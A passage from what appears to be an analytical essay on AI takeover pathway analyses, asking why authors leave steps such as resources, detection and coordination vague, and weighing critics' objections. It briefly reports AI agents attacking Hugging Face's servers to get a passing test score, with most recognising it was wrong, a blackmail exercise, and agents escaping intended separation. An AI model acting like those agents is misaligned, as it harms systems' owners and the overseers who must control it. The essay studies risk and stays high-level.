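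Other authors give different reasons for omitting detail. Carlsmith finds the interactions too complicated to analyse, Dung considers the answer obvious, and Barrett and Baum leave society's defences out of their model. RAND's team writes that it is unclear how AI could bring about the geoengineering disaster. Some of these authors may have had security concerns they didn't mention, but their stated reasons are believable and are enough to explain the omissions.

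Evidence about whether fuller versions exist is weaker. Sienicki and Sienicki don't mention one when they explain the scope of their work, but a restricted version might exist without being mentioned publicly.

The location of the gaps is better evidence of whether detail is withheld because it is dangerous. Nearly every step has some details that could help an attacker and others that seem safe to publish.

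| Step | Detail that could help an attacker | Detail that seems safe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal | How to train an AI to do harm | Why training can produce goals that nobody intended |
| Loss of developer control | Software flaws that would let an AI out | Why companies give AI more freedom |
| Physical resources | Working methods of fraud or theft | Whose name is on the accounts, and who could close them |
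| Detection and response | Ways to evade particular investigators | How long institutions took to respond to past incidents |
| Coordination between AI systems | Ways to hide messages | What each AI would gain by joining a plot or reporting it |
| Catastrophic act or seizure of power | How to make or use a weapon | How many people could survive |
| Irreversibility | How to stop survivors from rebuilding | What survivors would need in order to rebuild |

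The catastrophic act accounts for only seven of the 43 steps that authors leave abstract in the comparison, while coordination accounts for eight. If authors were withholding detail because it is dangerous, they should leave the catastrophic act abstract most often, because methods of mass killing are the most obviously dangerous information. A terrorist would learn almost nothing from details about coordination, such as how AI systems divide the gains from a plot. Caution more plausibly explains some of the gaps on resources and detection, because criminals could use details about fraud and evasion.

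RAND's report is especially hard to reconcile with a general policy of silence, since its lead author discussed all three of its threats in Scientific American. The figures in the article describe effects and don't explain how to carry out an attack, so the report earned the highest grade on the catastrophic act without having to publish a method. A safe explanation of the report's weakest steps would mostly concern owners, workers and officials.

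Some safety researchers have tried to make their findings more vivid. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the blackmail exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. This is one person's account of one experiment, and details of how a fictional engineer was blackmailed would be of little help to a criminal. Still, it suggests that safety researchers don't always prefer to say less.

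### Delays, failures and bargains

Caution most clearly fails to explain why harmless details are missing. Authors who feared helping an attacker could still have described how long institutions take to respond, why warnings fail to reach the right people, and what would make cooperation worthwhile for an AI.

Much of this information is public, as it was for the Medicare breach. That case came too late for older analyses, but they could have used official inquiries into earlier disasters, which often publish a timeline of who knew what and when. Explaining the economics of a conspiracy requires even less sensitive material, since invented numbers are enough to show when an AI would do better by reporting the plot.

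Sienicki and Sienicki are again a useful test because they have considered what is safe to publish. Their account of how people would stop an AI gives no times, but they list institutional response times among the things researchers should measure. They also propose estimating the probability that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and the probability that intervention then succeeds. They would probably not ask others to collect these figures if they were withholding them as too dangerous to publish.

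### When a harmless part completes a dangerous whole

Someone who favors caution can reply that no part is harmless by itself. Suppose a report mentions that a certain bank doesn't review large payments at weekends. Most readers can't use this, but it may be all that a thief with stolen passwords still needs to know.

Lewis and colleagues accept that information can work like a piece of a puzzle. In their version, a piece is less hazardous when many others are missing, and the pieces that are hardest to find are the most hazardous. This helps show when the reply succeeds. The thief in the example lacks only one easy piece. Somebody trying to use a pathway analysis to cause an AI catastrophe would lack nearly all of them, including a way to keep control of a factory once its owners object, so an average response time would add very little. That figure could become more sensitive if other people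 solved the harder problems, and Lewis and colleagues advise authors to consider future as well as present hazards.

The danger also depends on how specific the information is. An author could report that banks in a sample took between one and nine days to freeze suspicious accounts, without identifying the slowest bank or explaining why it was slow. That range would be enough for readers to judge whether an AI could move its money before its accounts were frozen.

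The harm from publishing a detail also depends on who might use it. Lewis and colleagues think that sharing easily discovered information does little harm when the likely attackers are few and highly capable, because those attackers already know it or will soon work it out. A superintelligence would be such an attacker. Leaving obvious details out of a philosophy paper would hardly slow it down, but would keep the people who might stop it from learning about the problem. Omitting the same details could do more to hinder ordinary criminals and weaker AI systems, since they may be unable to work them out for themselves.

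Almost any fact might be useful to somebody, so without some limit, authors could use the puzzle argument to excuse any omission. An author who relies on it should at least be able to tell a trusted reviewer which dangerous plan the missing detail would complete.

### How biologists handle omissions

Biologists have more experience with this problem, because some of their data could help somebody make a weapon. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a weakness in the screening of DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard. Further work should probably be left to professional threat assessors who work under security classification. The public can then learn that a weakness exists while a smaller group investigates how serious it is.

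Biologists also publish general frameworks for assessing threats. In 2016, the US Department of Defense and other agencies asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to study the dangers of synthetic biology. The resulting framework, described in *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, helps biologists, public health experts and intelligence experts identify the bottlenecks and barriers that limit misuse. An analysis can name a barrier so that defenders know what to protect, without explaining how to overcome it.

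Review can come too late if it happens only at publication. In 2011, two research groups submitted papers on how a dangerous bird flu virus might spread between people, and an advisory board to the US government recommended against publishing them. The dispute led to a moratorium on similar research and to high-level international meetings. Lewis and colleagues warn that public disputes like this draw attention to the information someone wants to suppress. They recommend deciding how to handle risky results before doing the work. They also suggest verifying who gets access to the sensitive parts, as a compromise between openness and secrecy.

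A pathway analysis could do something similar. Suppose an author knows a way for the AI in charge of a delivery firm to hide its purchases from auditors, and worries that embezzlers would copy it. The published version could leave out the method but state that it takes at least three months and would fail at any firm that checks its accounts daily. It could add that three experienced auditors read the full explanation and two found it convincing.

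The botulinum case shows that labelling the omission would not be enough. The researchers said openly what they had left out and why, but doubts about their findings emerged only after other laboratories had the bacteria and could run their own tests. The three auditors would likewise need the full explanation and the freedom to say publicly if it doesn't work.

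## Whether the gaps show uncertainty or weak arguments

Trusted reviewers can check a method that an author keeps secret, but most pathway analyses probably have no secret method to check. Some writers may have left a step vague because nobody could predict how it would happen. Others may never have asked whether it could happen at all, in which case their argument is weaker than it looks. A step such as "the AI acquires resources" could be vague for either reason, so readers have to work out how much of the argument depends on it.

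### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

People who attribute the gaps to uncertainty often compare AI to a chess champion. An amateur who plays the champion can be nearly certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. An amateur who could predict all those moves would be as good as the champion. On this view, sceptics who demand to know exactly how a superintelligence would win are asking for something nobody less capable could provide.

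Chess ratings show how precise such a prediction can be. Under the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's should score on average:

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76 per cent, 400 points gives 91 per cent, and 800 points gives 99 per cent. The formula uses no information about openings or tactics.

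As Sotala conceded, each added detail makes a particular story less likely, but the whole class of stories it belongs to stays as likely as before. Suppose burglars break into ten of a city's 500,000 homes on an average night. The chance that they will break into a particular house tonight is 1 in 50,000, but the chance that they will break into at least one is over 99.99 per cent. A police chief can therefore have good reason to expect a burglary without being able to say which house.

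Authors also have some reason to think they would get the details wrong. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast of how AI would develop and how society would react. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call the technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say the social ones were wrong overall, even about the direction of change. Kokotajlo has conceded this. This is only one forecaster's record, but it suggests that institutional responses are harder to predict than an AI's abilities.

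But ratings summarise past games, just as the police chief relies on past crimes. AI systems have no such record of conflict with whole societies, so Dung's comparison to Magnus Carlsen has the same problem.

Skill also matters less in some games than in others. In noughts and crosses, the best player in the world can only draw against a careful child. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the room to improve on human performance "headroom", and considers how much exists in the activities that would matter an open question. Grace guesses there is a lot, though not everywhere. An AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic.

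Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, two skills it might need for a takeover. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that nothing would have driven human evolution to the limit of such skills. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability also depends on training and tools, including AI, so better AI can improve human performance too. Researchers could test part of this by comparing AI systems with well-equipped human teams.

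Chess players also start with equal forces, but an AI that has just escaped from a laboratory may have no resources. If the champion had only a king and two pawns against a full set, the ratings would not predict the result well.

Uncertainty should also make an author less confident. An author who doesn't know how an AI would get past banks, network operators and the police has reason to consider a wide range of probabilities, including low ones.

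### What an easy takeover would explain

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, reconstructs the classic argument for AI risk, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He finds that it depends heavily on the premise that some AIs could take over the world "very easily, with a very high probability of success", and by many different methods. If so, an author has little need to describe any one method, because blocking it would make little difference.

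The same premise also helps explain why an AI would try. An AI that is sure to win doesn't have to weigh the consequences of failure. Its developers may have trained it not to lie or kill, but with so many methods available, it can probably find one that doesn't break its rules as it understands them. And if taking over has almost no downside, even a slight benefit is reason enough.

Carlsmith illustrates this with an example he recalls from Bostrom, in which an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure that it has succeeded. A takeover could add at most 0.1 percentage points to its chance of success. If the attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed, the chance of success falls to 99 per cent at best, so the AI would do better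 not to try.

If a takeover might fail, the AI has to weigh attacking against cooperating, and the choice depends on its chance of winning, as in the formula Sotala borrows from Shulman. A vague account of how an AI would win therefore also weakens the account of why it would attack, even though most analyses describe motives in more detail than methods. Carlsmith calls his own 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of paying too little attention to these trade-offs.

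One reader of Carlsmith's post argued that an AI would often do better without a violent takeover. It could ask for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a huge number of paperclips, while a war would be expensive and might destroy it. Another reader replied that a takeover doesn't have to be violent, since an AI could spread an ideology that led people to submit willingly. That would avoid a war, but an author would then have to explain how the ideology persuaded enough people.

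### Ten routes with a step in common

Sotala's argument from many routes can be strong even if each route is unlikely. Suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5 per cent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

An author could then be right to take the danger seriously without knowing which route an AI would follow.

Suppose every route also requires an AI to keep running after people try to switch it off, and the AI has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If the 5 per cent figures are conditional on its success, the total is 0.10 × 0.40, or about 4 per cent.

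Most of that fall comes from adding another hurdle to every route. The table shows that whether the routes share this hurdle matters more when there are more routes.

| Number of routes | No extra hurdle | A separate 10% hurdle on each route | One 10% hurdle shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39% | 9.9% |

Finding more routes to catastrophe can raise its estimated total probability if each route has a separate hurdle, but if all the routes share one hurdle, that total can't exceed 10 per cent.

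The total also depends on whether the original 5 per cent figures already allow for the shared hurdle. If they do, each route must have a 50 per cent chance once an AI is past the hurdle, and the ten routes together come to just under 10 per cent. The same ten estimates can therefore give a total of about 40, 10 or 4 per cent, and readers can't tell which is right if the author hasn't described the step.

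Of the steps that authors most often leave abstract, detection and response comes closest to being shared by every route, since all twelve analyses in the comparison need it. But different institutions would respond to different threats. A bank might stop a theft, a health agency might contain an epidemic, and voters might resist a gradual loss of influence. An AI that got past the bank wouldn't automatically get past the others, though a government too divided to act could make several of them easier to get past at once.

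Routes that begin with an escape share the step of taking resources against their owners' wishes, but those in which people give an AI control do not. Coordination is a shared step only if no AI is far enough ahead to act alone.

### Critics of the arguments

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines mathematical results that some researchers use to argue that AI will seek power. Thorstad argues that something can be useful for a goal without an agent pursuing it at any cost. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank for it, even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI agents would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds that the theorems mostly support weaker claims, such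 as that an agent has some incentive to avoid being shut down.

Carlsmith's argument can withstand much of this criticism, because it doesn't depend on theorems and requires only some of the AI systems in use to seek power. If companies used thousands of very different systems, a single power-seeking one might be enough. But the others wouldn't share its aims, so an author would have to explain why they didn't help people stop it.

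Recent incidents also make it harder to dismiss power-seeking as a purely theoretical worry. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses three from 2026: the attack on Hugging Face, an incident involving RubyGems in May, and the breach of the Australian health portal in June. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score, which is far from seeking permanent control of humanity, so the gap Thorstad identified remains.

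Thorstad also discusses a "wise fool" problem, which critics including Müller and Cannon (2021) had raised earlier. Many arguments describe an AI that is clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or respond to reasons not to. Müller and Cannon argue that the argument for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, but the claim that intelligence can go with any goal is about a narrower skill at achieving goals. A generally intelligent AI might reconsider its goals.

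The obvious reply is that understanding a moral reason doesn't guarantee acting on it, as many human criminals show. The Hugging Face attack strengthens this reply, because METR found agents that recognised the attack was wrong, and only one that refused to take part. The attack does less to answer another part of the objection, that authors simply assume the AI is clever enough to win "despite limited starting resources and active human opposition".

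Thorstad also argues that anyone who describes a threat has to show that people couldn't easily fix it, a criticism that applies directly to detection and response. If an AI can hide its spending only from firms that check their accounts once a month, a firm could prevent this by checking every day. But somebody has to know about the weakness and have a reason to pay for the fix, so a fix that is easy in theory may still come too late.

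Grace doubts that greater intelligence would bring power in the way many arguments suppose. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the ocean because of what societies have learned and built. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would still need help from a society, and people could refuse to let it own property, earn wages or hold office.

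The best reply is that an AI might not have to work alone. Grace accepts that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over the world, and considers the amount of AI labour an open empirical question. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used a message board to work as a group, which makes the lone genius a less useful comparison. In one of the reassuring futures that Grace imagined in 2022, people mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, such as a prompt into a picture, without trying to achieve anything in the world. That future now looks less plausible because companies use large numbers of agents.

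Grace's point about property and wages has held up better. Luna, the AI that runs a shop for Andon Labs, is not named on the shop's lease, and greater intelligence alone would not have changed that.

Grace also applies the usual argument for AI risk to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from most people's, they can do far more than any individual, and they seek power, yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity. One possible reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to carry out a terrible plan. Grace answers that the argument about AI should then include that difference. It would have to explain how an AI could carry out its plan without willing humans, which is the part of the resources step that most authors leave out. Grace still concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

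Mueller (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, calls artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can match people at most mental tasks, an illusion that distorts the governance of digital technology. Many of these arguments use the concept, but several pathway analyses can do without it. Carlsmith's argument requires AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and RAND lists specific abilities an AI would need. A critic would have to show that those abilities are out of reach, which became harder in 2026 as AI systems became able to do far more of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

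### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor centre their argument on the gap between ability and success. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they propose "unpacking intelligence into distinct underlying concepts, capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change its surroundings. According to dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who expect superintelligence tend to assume that more capable models will inevitably become more powerful, an assumption that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

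They argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Even if the AI running a delivery firm became ten times better at planning routes, the bank would still take instructions from the firm's directors. This is a fair criticism of any analysis that goes straight from an AI's intelligence to its control of factories.

Their opponents reply that capability can be used to get power. The journalist Derek Thompson, who greatly admires the essay, describes the opposing view that AI able to write its own code could build better AI, which would build better AI still. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this wouldn't remove the outside limits. But a very capable AI might pay or persuade the people who enforce those limits, which is one reason their prediction about persuasion matters so much. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal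 Technology* also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning its goals with their own.

Events in 2026 have weakened two of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They wrote in 2025 that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. They also wrote that controlling AI without alignment didn't seem particularly hard. But OpenAI failed to keep the agents in that test apart, though it had meant to.

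Other parts of the attack support them. The agents showed that they could break into Hugging Face's servers, but not that they could keep their access once someone opposed them.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, say that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Their point is about people who misuse AI, but an AI acting without permission wouldn't have to wait either. They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their security weaknesses, and paying experts to report flaws.

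They also describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming, and doubt that it can pass the necessary laws, provide the money and get many agencies to work together. Critics who expect institutions to stop a dangerous AI therefore also have to explain how the defences would get built.

### The cost of writing out the details

Some gaps may exist simply because a vague account of an AI catastrophe is quicker to write and harder to ridicule than a detailed one. To write a detailed account, an author would need to know about banking, computer security, public health and the law. A specialist in any of these fields could find a mistake, and readers might then dismiss the whole analysis. Most of the details would probably turn out wrong even if the author was right about the danger.

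The pattern of gaps fits this explanation fairly well. Philosophers mostly explain goals, which they can do without learning, for example, how a bank freezes an account. RAND's team, which had scientific training, produced the best account of physical effects. Chin presented a concrete chain of events for sudden loss of control, but borrowed it from fiction.

Critics of AI risk can also be reluctant to give details. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the *AI 2027* team has pressed them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045 and considers their refusal a weakness. They reply that such forecasting makes sense only for people who already accept the other side's assumptions, and that human choices could lead to radically different futures.

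The work needed to fill in a step explains why an author left it blank, but it gives no reason to believe that the step would happen. Suppose nobody has checked whether an AI could keep control of a factory, because checking would take a year. Readers then know as little about the answer as they would if the author had been careless.

### A test for each gap

Readers can judge how much a gap matters, without knowing why the author left it, by asking whether the conclusion depends on the missing step. The step is dispensable if the conclusion could be true without it or any substitute. It is replaceable if another route would lead to the same conclusion, though the author then has to explain that route. It is required if the conclusion fails without it.

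A gap in a required step can leave the total probability very uncertain, like the closed box in the invented fault tree. The risk may still be high enough to justify concern, but that uncertainty doesn't support Dung's conclusion that AI *will* disempower humanity.

The table applies the test to three kinds of conclusion.

| Missing step | An escaped AI overpowers people | An AI that people put in charge turns on them | People lose influence gradually |
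|---|---|---|---|
| Taking resources against their owners' wishes | Required | Replaceable, if the AI can keep what people gave it | Dispensable |
| Getting past detection and response | Required | Required | Required |
| Coordinating with other AI systems | Replaceable, if one AI is far ahead | Replaceable, if one AI is far ahead | Dispensable |

The gap on resources most weakens stories about escape. An author who claims only that AI will somehow overpower people can instead describe companies and governments handing over control, which Sotala, Carlsmith, and Kulveit and colleagues all explain. The AI must then keep the resources it was given when their owners change their minds, and published accounts contain very little about how it would do so.

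Every conclusion in the table depends on the detection and response step. An author could try to avoid this step by assuming an AI so capable that no response would matter, but that is Carlsmith's premise about easy takeover again, and it needs its own support. Uncertainty is a better reason for leaving this step abstract than it is for resources, given how badly Kokotajlo's social predictions turned out. An author can reasonably decline to predict what a particular government would decide, but should still say how long an AI would need to go unnoticed.

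An author can remove the coordination gap by assuming that one AI is far ahead of the rest, so it looks like the least damaging of these gaps. But Sotala doubts that anyone could keep such a lead for more than a few years. Carlsmith is more hopeful about preventing one AI from gaining that kind of dominance than about preventing a group of AIs with different values from taking over together, and he calls the lack of attention to such groups an important weak point in the classic arguments.

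Several AIs with similar abilities might not all be on the same side. The reader who doubted that violence would be worthwhile also expected future wars to be fought between mixed groups of humans and AIs, since AIs would have no strong reason to unite against people. An author who expects them to unite has to explain why none of them would get a better deal from the humans.
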